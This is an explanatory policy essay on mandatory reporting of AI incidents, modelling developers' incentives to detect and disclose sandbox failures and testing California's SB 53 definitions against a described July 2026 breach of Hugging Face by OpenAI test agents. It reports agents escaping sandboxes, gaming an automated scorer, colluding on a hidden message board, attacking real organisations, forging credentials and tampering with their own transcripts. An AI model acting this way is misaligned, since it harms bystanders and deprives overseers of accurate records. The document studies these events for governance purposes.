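# Mandatory reporting of AI misbehaviour and its effect on the disclosure of sandbox failures

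## What a sandbox failure is and who learns of it

Mandatory reporting of AI misbehaviour legally requires companies that build advanced AI systems to tell a public authority when one of those systems does something nobody intended. The European Union and a few US states have enacted such requirements, and other governments are considering them. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (2026), the Australian government agreed in November 2026 to consider one after an agent built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into government data. Many of the events behind the current proposals happened during training or testing, before any customer used the system. At that stage, the developer is usually the first to know about the misbehaviour, and sometimes the only one.

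The systems at issue are AI agents, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own. Unlike a chatbot that returns text, an agent can run code, open files or fill in a web form, then look at the result and carry on. Developers train agents by setting them many tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, a method known as reinforcement learning, and test them by setting tasks and counting the successes. For both, the agent needs a computer to work on, preferably one where its mistakes do no harm.

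OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation, while restricting what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. For some tasks, the company also disables internet access. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because many tasks require the agent to download software from outside.

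Models sold to the public also come with monitoring for misuse and with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Developers remove these safeguards for some tests. A filter that stops a hacking attempt also hides whether the attempt would have worked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this reason in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) for running such tests without the safeguards it ships, and adds that the practice is safe only if the test environment contains the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates the most capable models, says in its *Incident Report* that it switched off the developers' filters for its cybersecurity tests and also gave the agents internet access, to see what a capable human attacker could do. The tests that depend most on the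 sandbox are therefore those in which testers have told the agent to break into things.

### Two ways to fail

An agent may get past a barrier its operator put up. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

A sandbox may also have been open to the internet from the start. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environment. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the simulation.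 Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, and it concedes that the distinction is not sharp. The misunderstanding doesn't fully account for the models' behaviour, because in four of the six runs the model's written reasoning shows that it had realised the target was real, and this did not make it stop.

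A sandbox failure occurs when an AI system acts outside its sandbox, whether because it broke out or because someone set the sandbox up wrongly. A reporting rule about models that evade their controls would cover OpenAI's case but might well miss Anthropic's, even though the effect on the owner of a breached database would be nearly the same.

AISI's case falls just outside even the wider definition. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. AISI says no model escaped its sandbox, which is correct because it had deliberately allowed internet access.

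### From the event to the public

Suppose a developer is training an agent to run the office of a made-up furniture company, and one task is to book a lorry. The sandbox contains a fake haulage firm, but a contractor has left a connection open, and the agent books with a real firm instead. A driver spends the morning looking for an address that does not exist. The developer counts the run as a success and stores the transcript with a hundred thousand others.

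A sandbox failure may not show in the developer's results, so it goes unnoticed unless software is monitoring the outgoing traffic or someone happens to read the transcript. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them on 23 and 24 July, and only because OpenAI's announcement two days before had prompted it to look. AISI was quicker. Its agents misbehaved from 25 to 28 July, and on the 28th a general security alarm picked up data leaving a test system, though AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran.

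Who learns of a sandbox failure depends partly on how the first person to see it classifies it. An engineer reading the transcript may see a broken test, a funny story for the office, a security matter or something the law has a name for. If she decides that it is a broken test, she closes the connection and nobody above her hears of it. Information can fail to reach managers in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

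Vague rules also leave room for companies to act in bad faith. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how car manufacturers under investigation told the US road-safety regulator that their defects were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled cars for those same defects.

If the engineer calls it an incident, someone has to notify the haulage firm, a government, or both. That may take time, because the investigation is unfinished, the lawyers want to see the letter, and it may not be obvious whom to write to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the intrusion there, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic notified the affected organisations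 three days after identifying the incidents, though at first it could reach only two of the three.

The developer can apologise to the haulage firm and pay for the diesel without making the failure public. Then no other customer of the contractor checks for the same open connection. Anthropic published three days after giving notice. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and according to Fischer and Presta it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

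People affected by a sandbox failure may learn of it late because the developer was slow to detect it (detection lag) or slow to tell them after discovering it (disclosure lag), and the two delays call for different remedies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which was detection lag. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the wait by days at most.

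### Who else can reveal it

The victim can learn of a sandbox failure if it notices the effects. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. The two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had not noticed anything. The haulage firm in the invented case made a wasted trip but has no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

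Outside evaluators are better placed, though the developer often sets limits on them. AISI disclosed its incident because the test was its own. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline begins in May.

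Journalists can force a company to disclose a failure, as they did with Google, but someone has to tip them off or leave evidence for them to find. Employees know the most about these failures, but they also take the greatest risk in reporting them. Wei and Heim find in the literature on other industries that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people do not report, and that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous.

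*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, lists independent research and disclosures by AI companies, by the companies their agents had breached and by government evaluators as the ways the public learned of the recent incidents. The list includes no mandatory reports. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says that OpenAI and Anthropic could very easily have kept their incidents to themselves, and that the public cannot know whether such things had already happened a hundred times that year. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say how many more there may have been.

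### Harm, incident, near miss

Harm is damage to somebody or something. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but foreseeably could have. Definitions of "incident" differ, and what a reporting duty covers depends on which one it uses.

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these, including a near miss, is a hazard. The lorry booking is an incident because the haulier's wasted diesel is a financial loss, which counts as harm to property. If the firm's website had rejected the order, the agent's conduct would have been a hazard. Wei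 and Heim use "incident" for both.

US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set. Hoefer points out that the event counts whether or not anyone outside the developer is harmed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance's definition of a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, whereas the OECD defines a near miss in terms of harm. A lawyer could argue for or against counting the lorry booking under the US guidance, because the agent did what the task asked but in the wrong environment.

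Near misses matter because there are so many of them. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and under 1 per cent did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions. If they are similar, a duty to report only harmful incidents would miss most of the evidence, probably including AISI's case. In that case, a human reviewer refused the malicious code and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several instances. However, a threshold low enough to include every oddity would produce more reports than their readers could handle.

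### Telling a government and telling the public

Reuters reported in September 2026, in an explainer carried by CNA, that no general US federal statute required developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents they judge material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks, but a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it. California has a reporting duty for AI developers, and similar duties take effect in New York and Illinois at the beginning of 2027. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office, though Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

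A developer can tell an authority in confidence things it would never publish, such as how it builds its sandboxes. Mickens, who favours openness, grants that OpenAI has reason to keep that private. The authority can also act on an early, incomplete account. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found its incident, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, and published later.

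A confidential report to a regulator does not by itself reach other developers. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI observes that the EU regime does not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had also gone public, and companies that had been unaware of a breach found out as a result. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, that search would have had to wait until the regulator shared the information.

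A duty to report in confidence could lead companies to publish more or to publish less. A company that has filed a report has already done much of the investigating, and it may prefer to publish its own account before an official discloses the failure or it leaks. But Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would find useful. Everything the company then says publicly has to be consistent with the report, and the easiest way to ensure that is to publish very little.

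## How a duty to report could reduce what is found and told

Besides warning of guarded public statements, critics of a reporting duty raise three objections: lawmakers would define a reportable event too early, companies and officials would argue about wording instead of safety, and developers would find fewer failures and disclose fewer of those they found. No one appears to have published all three as a single argument. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes the closest remarks, from Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business.

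### Definitions that outlive their events

A legal definition becomes outdated when it stays in force after new kinds of events have replaced those that prompted it. This is a serious problem only if the failures worth knowing about change quickly, legal definitions change slowly, and companies report little beyond what the definition covers.

Laseter says AI systems are changing too fast for anyone to evaluate them like mature technologies, and that testing can itself expose risks that neither developers nor regulators fully anticipate. His colleague Patrick Higgins, who manages a Darden institute for ethical AI in business, warns against treating governance as "a static set of rules", although he is talking about how organisations govern their own AI.

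Definitions already show some sign of persisting. New York and Illinois adopted essentially the same definition as California, and it will soon apply in both states. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, accept much of this and still favour a duty to report. They expect the scope of reporting to change as some kinds of event become well understood and new ones appear, so they want legislators to give an agency limited power to revise it. That would help only if the agency acted faster than a legislature, and companies could still report no more than the rules required.

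### Arguments over wording

When a legal duty depends on what a word means, a company has reason to dispute the meaning. The dispute is hard to settle if the word is vague and the facts are not yet known.

Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for relying on concepts, such as deception, that are difficult to prove. An agent that broke rules to finish a task may have deceived its developer, or it may have just used every means available. Telling the two apart could take an investigation that hasn't been done yet. They point out that a report is supposed to produce this information, so a law that requires it before a report is filed reverses the proper order.

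Informed people can disagree widely about the same events. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent failures at frontier developers on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, and rejects the idea that models outsmarted their keepers. A lawyer who took that view could argue that none of the failures was a loss of control. But Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime, so people who disagree about what to call the failures can still agree that companies should report them.

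The field has no settled vocabulary. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incidents" among the main findings of its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) attributes differences between reporting forms to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. It also describes the approach of the European Commission, which expects companies to complete a report in stages. The Commission first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves definitive root causes to the final version. A company can answer those first questions without deciding whether its model deceived anybody, but it still has to decide whether the event counts as an incident.

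Lawmakers who try to prevent arguments over wording may make the law more likely to fall behind the technology. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who is sceptical of disclosure mandates, recommends focusing on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. A narrow, precise class leaves less to argue about, but a precise description of what went wrong in 2026 is likely to go out of date sooner than a vague one.

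### Less looking and less telling

Laseter wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure. He says the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Thierer says reports could also lead to lawsuits, and that mandates sometimes backfire and produce information of little use.

These arguments assume that mandatory disclosure is riskier for a company than voluntary disclosure, which is not obvious. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, replies to Thierer that a well-designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably.

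A legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may also deter some developers from testing rigorously, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in a duty that covers only what a risk assessment finds, if no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be. A company can then escape the duty by doing a poor assessment or none.

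Other fields offer some evidence that companies hide damaging findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes companies burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance. However, it attributes the problem to liability and recommends disclosure mandates as part of the solution. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, but that fear would also deter companies from volunteering information. Neither work shows that a duty to report makes companies hide more than they would without one.

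### Why governments might need a duty anyway

The case for a duty to report starts with how little governments know about the models developers use internally. Arnold and Llerena expect frontier developers to be the first users of their own models, which will most often be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. Officials who examine only released products are therefore usually studying older, less capable models.

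Kolt and colleagues say that government has less information about AI than industry does, and that this gap has often caught regulators off guard. Early drafts of the EU AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Critics are right that early definitions tend to be poor, but this is partly because their drafters had so little information.

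Public records don't fill the gap. The public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of AI harms by 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. It covered only tangible harm from systems already in use, so it left out near misses and would have excluded most of what happens in a sandbox.

Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A developer that publishes a failure attracts headlines and official questions that a rival with the same failure can avoid by keeping quiet. Arnold and Llerena expect this to continue as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary. Kolt and colleagues add that developers may hesitate to share information without assurance that their competitors will too. A duty that applies to every frontier developer would provide that assurance if the others complied.

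Chris Parker, also at Darden, compares the problem to product recalls. Manufacturers sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators can observe, so an effective system gives them reasons to come forward and imposes credible consequences if they don't. The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic can replace a faulty car part, whereas an AI system may behave differently with each set of instructions. But Parker's point about consequences applies to any duty to report, since a company that would rather stay silent will comply only if silence would harm it more than reporting.

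### Whether to report a known failure

Suppose a developer has found a failure and cares only about money. Reporting costs it an amount *c*, which includes the legal work, the bad press and the extra scrutiny. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the failure comes out anyway, through a victim, a journalist or an employee. In that case the developer loses *F*, which includes any fine and the damage from having hidden the failure. It reports if

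*c* < *q* × *F*.

If, for illustration, *c* is $5m, *q* is 0.3 and *F* is $1m, silence costs the developer $0.3m on average and reporting costs $5m, so the developer keeps quiet. Reporting would be cheaper only if *F* exceeded about $16.7m, which is $5m divided by 0.3. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if the failure were certain to come out, the developer would lose $1m by hiding it and $5m by reporting it.

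The $1m fine is the maximum per violation under California's law, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A developer that hides a failure also risks losing its customers' trust. If that loss would be $10m, adding a $1m fine raises the average cost of silence from $3m to $3.3m, and the developer still keeps quiet. If the loss would be $20m, the developer reports even without a fine. The fine changes the decision only when the loss of trust would be between about $15.7m and $16.7m. A fine of this size would therefore affect few developers' decisions, unless the authority counted one hidden failure as many violations.

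A duty can also affect the decision by changing *c* or *q*. If $3m of the $5m reporting cost comes from looking worse than silent rivals, and the duty makes those rivals report too, *c* falls to $2m and the developer reports once *F* exceeds about $6.7m. If inspections or whistleblower protection raise *q* to 0.6 while *c* stays at $5m, the threshold for *F* is about $8.3m. But if plaintiffs can use the report and *c* rises to $8m, with *q* still at 0.3, the threshold is about $26.7m. Supporters and critics of a duty can both accept this rule but disagree about which of these changes would be largest.

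Sometimes *q* is close to 1 without any law. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October 2026 in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to. Neely attributes their openness to the certainty that the other party would publish, but concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

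Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain this way. The first two organisations it contacted in July had noticed nothing, which suggests the chance of exposure was low. Anthropic may have expected a reputation for candour to outweigh the embarrassment, which would make *c* small or even negative. Or it may have thought it owed the victims an explanation. A duty to report would matter most for developers with neither motive.

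### Whether to look for one

A duty to report usually applies only to what a company knows. It can therefore make knowledge expensive.

Suppose the same developer is deciding whether to search its test records, again with invented numbers. The search costs $1m and has a 50 per cent chance of finding a failure. Finding one is worth $4m to the developer because it can then fix the sandbox and discard a worthless test result. If the finding brings no other cost, the search is worth $2m on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer goes ahead.

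Under a duty to report, each finding also brings a cost, *K*, which is either the cost of reporting it or the expected cost of hiding it, because the developer will choose the cheaper. The search now pays only if 0.5 × ($4m − *K*) is more than $1m, so *K* must be below $2m. The table keeps *q* at 0.3 and assumes that a developer that never looked faces no penalty.

| Loss if a hidden failure comes out (*F*) | Cost of reporting (*c*) | Average cost of silence | What the developer would do with a finding | Does it search? |
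|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $5m | $0.3m | Hide it | Yes |
| $10m | $5m | $3m | Hide it | No |
| $20m | $5m | $6m | Report it | No |
| $20m | $1.5m | $6m | Report it | Yes |

With a small penalty, the developer searches for failures but doesn't report them, while a penalty large enough to make it report what it finds also makes it prefer not to search. As long as reporting costs $5m, no value of *F* leads to a report, and when *F* is $10m the duty ends the search without producing any reports.

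Making the search free wouldn't produce a report either. With *F* at $10m, the developer would go back to searching but hide what it found, because a finding worth $4m would cost it only $3m. With *F* at $20m, a finding would cost it $5m, so it still wouldn't search. Cutting the cost of reporting below $2m would lead it to search and report, provided that *F* stayed high enough to make silence cost more than reporting. Safe harbours are meant to lower that cost. The developer would also search if finding a failure were worth more than $7m to it, or if not searching carried an expected penalty of more than $1.5m. Such a penalty would amount to a duty to monitor alongside the duty to report.

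A duty to report can make developers look less for failures, as critics argue, but only if developers gain little from finding them and can safely remain ignorant. Both conditions are doubtful for sandbox failures. A developer needs to know whether its agents completed a test or cheated, and an open connection that goes unnoticed could cause a much larger breach later. Ignorance is safer when a failure leaves the test results looking normal and nobody outside notices it.

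### When silence is bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a reason to think that companies might disclose risks without any duty to do so. Suppose three developers' products have expected harms of $1m, $5m and $9m. Customers know these figures but not which belongs to whom, so they treat each company as average, at $5m. The safest developer gains by proving its figure. The remaining two then average $7m, so the $5m developer gains by proving its figure too. Only the $9m developer stays silent, and customers can infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling, and where it works, a duty to disclose adds nothing.

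*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that unravelling stops if some companies may not know their own risk. For example, the $9m developer could stay silent alongside three developers that have never measured their risk and have an expected harm of $5m each. If customers can't tell the four apart, they will expect the average harm of $6m from each, which is too low for the $9m developer and too high for the other three.

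Polinsky and Shavell then ask how a duty to report affects whether a company investigates its product's risk. In their model, investigating costs money, and customers buy less when they expect more harm. The invented figures above can illustrate this if each developer earns $20m minus the harm customers expect, and a developer that has not yet investigated is equally likely to find expected harm of $1m, $5m or $9m.

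Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that looks earns $19m or $15m if it has good news to publish. If it finds $9m, it keeps quiet, is taken for a $6m company and earns $14m. A developer that looks therefore earns $16m on average. One that doesn't look is also taken for a $6m company and earns $14m, so looking is worth $2m.

If every company obeys a duty to report, customers know that a silent developer has learned nothing, so they expect $5m of harm from it and it earns $15m. A developer that looks earns $19m, $15m or $11m, which also averages $15m, so it gains nothing by looking. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, looking has some value because a company can adjust its price to what it learns, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.

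In the model, either system can be better for society. A duty makes companies reveal everything they know, but they learn less than they would without one. This is the best theoretical support for critics of a duty on AI developers, but it doesn't support their claim that developers would disclose more failures without one. The additional information that reaches the public in the model is all good news, since companies that learn something bad keep it to themselves. However, the model leaves out a benefit of looking for risks, because companies in it cannot make a product safer after learning that it is dangerous. A developer that finds a hole in its sandbox can close it whether or not it tells anyone.

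In the 1990s, Jennifer Arlen identified another reason for companies not to look for misconduct. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring can increase what it pays by making those crimes more likely to come to light. Arlen and Kraakman compare ways of dealing with this in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). The arrangement they find most widely applicable sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If misconduct does $0.6m of harm and comes to light 30 per cent of the time, the reduced penalty is $2m, so the company still pays for the harm on average. Arlen and Kraakman found that neither the US federal sentencing guidelines nor state laws protecting companies' environmental audits gave companies proper incentives to monitor,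 investigate and report.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found in 1994 that an authority can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence. The authority fines a company that reports itself about as much as the company would expect to lose by keeping quiet. A developer with a 0.3 chance of exposure and a $20m loss if exposed would expect to lose $6m by keeping quiet. If reporting cost it $5m before any fine, it would still report as long as the fine were below $1m.

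### How well the theory fits AI developers

A silent developer may plausibly not know that a failure has happened. Anthropic did not know about its earliest incidents for about three months, so outsiders cannot assume that a silent developer is hiding something. A developer can bring in outside investigators to confirm a failure, as OpenAI did, but it cannot easily prove that it has had none. Unravelling, in which companies disclose because silence would look like guilt, depends on safe companies proving that they are safe, so it is unlikely to prompt much disclosure here.

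In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the people at risk are the customers, who punish a risky company by buying less. The victims of a sandbox failure may instead be bystanders such as Hugging Face or a haulage firm, and customers may not mind much. Polinsky and Shavell also find that a duty to disclose makes no difference where companies must compensate every victim regardless of fault, because buyers then have no need to know the risk. That result offers little guidance here, since Fischer and Presta report that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone.

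Some of the differences favour a duty to report. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each company sells a different product, so one company's disclosure doesn't affect the others. But OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A report of a sandbox failure can therefore be much more useful to other developers than to the company that makes it, and a company that is free to choose whether to report has little reason to consider that benefit.

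A duty to report also requires an authority that can sometimes establish what a company knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Arnold and Llerena call for investigative powers partly for this reason, and complain that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

Arlen and Kraakman's theory needs more adjustment to apply to AI agents. They write mainly about employees who break the law on purpose and whom the prospect of punishment can deter, although they say their basic conclusions can extend to unintentional wrongs. The threat of prosecution can't deter an AI agent, so the incentives have to work on the engineers, managers and contractors who build the sandbox and decide how closely to watch it.

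Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how much companies investigate, it should require them to disclose what they find. Regulators already require some investigation. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to monitor outgoing traffic from every sandbox, but it would have to know which checks were worth requiring, which it would learn partly from reports.

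### What each side should expect to see

The number of reports cannot by itself show whether a duty to report reduces disclosure. It may rise because there are more failures, because developers are looking harder or because the definition has widened. It may also stay at zero because the duty covers almost nothing. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which studies misbehaving agents, judges that nearly every incident it examines appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal question open. A duty that narrow can do little to discourage or increase disclosure.

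Failures that outsiders find are more informative. *Deviant Machines* uses the criminologists' term "dark figure" for incidents missing from the record, and reports that a dataset from the research lab Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. If a duty to report discourages developers from looking for failures or disclosing them, outsiders should be the first to find a growing share of them. *Deviant Machines* also calls for a count of the cases that developers contained, because a record of escapes alone cannot show how often the sandbox works.

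The predictions below apply to a duty broad enough to cover real sandbox failures. The best evidence would come from comparing the same companies before and after the duty took effect, or similar companies with and without one.

| What to watch | If the critics are right | If the supporters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developers search less, and detection lag grows | Developers search as much or more, and detection lag shrinks |
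| Who finds failures first | Outsiders find a growing share | Developers find and report a growing share |
| Reports to the authority | Companies file few, with the minimum of detail | Companies report failures that they would otherwise have hidden |
| Public accounts | Companies that used to publish become briefer or stop | Those companies continue, and previously silent ones begin |
| Doubtful cases | Companies argue that the event falls outside the definition | Companies give early notice and settle the classification later |
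| New kinds of failure | The old definition stays in force and misses them | The authority uses early reports to revise the definition |

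## The Hugging Face breach and the state definition of a critical safety incident

California's duty to report had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach gave lawyers and officials their first serious chance to test the definition of a reportable event that California shares with New York and Illinois.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, one was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work in groups. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per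 cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside study by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents came across a message board that one of them had set up inside OpenAI's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

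The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's automated scorer did not check how they had got the answers, but they believed it would, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and his co-authors conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own network, and on 20 July they linked those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.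 OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The detection lag was therefore nine days from the start of the attack, and the disclosure lag was one day.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June an alert led its security staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

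Outsiders know little about why those warnings had so little effect. Wijk and his co-authors focused on the week to 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question. A government would want a mandatory report to include that information.

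### What California requires companies to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the altering or copying of them, "that results in death or bodily injury" (weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it does);
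- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

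The July breach does not fit the provision on model weights. OpenAI says the agents took code, credentials and data from Hugging Face, and that nobody was hurt. The breach does not fit the provision on catastrophic harm either, because the damage was far below $1bn.

Loss of control is a closer match, since hundreds of agents spent days on an attack that OpenAI had not ordered and did not know about. But SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Arnold and Llerena likewise conclude that none of these three provisions covers the breach, because each requires actual harm.

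The thresholds can produce odd results. A developer would have to report losing control of a model if one person broke a wrist as a result, but not if the loss of control caused $900m of damage without injuring anyone, unless the provision on deception applied.

The research model was unreleased, but that makes no difference here because the reporting duty covers frontier models that a company uses only internally. The report form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

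### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining provision covers deception, and the breach has to meet every part of it. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but noted that nothing yet published showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports filled that gap. Wijk and his co-authors found that agents extensively researched how to alter or delete the transcripts of their actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one step, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that agents also forged credentials, which its systems accepted as genuine. If an employee altered company logs and used forged credentials, it would be hard to deny that this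 was deception.

On the August evidence, the breach probably involves deception of the kind the provision describes. The provision refers to monitoring but not to motive. Developers rely on transcripts to find out what their models have done, so a false transcript misleads them whatever the agent hoped to gain by it. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the agents were trying to fool the scoring software. In every case Wijk and his co-authors saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer and never a human. The California Legislature did not define "deceptive techniques", so a court could accept that argument.

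The developer probably can't rely on the exception for evaluations. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking. Arnold and Llerena add that, as far as they know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. The developer could reply that forging a credential is an ordinary hacking technique, so a hacking test is designed to bring it out. This argument is more persuasive about the credentials than about the transcripts.

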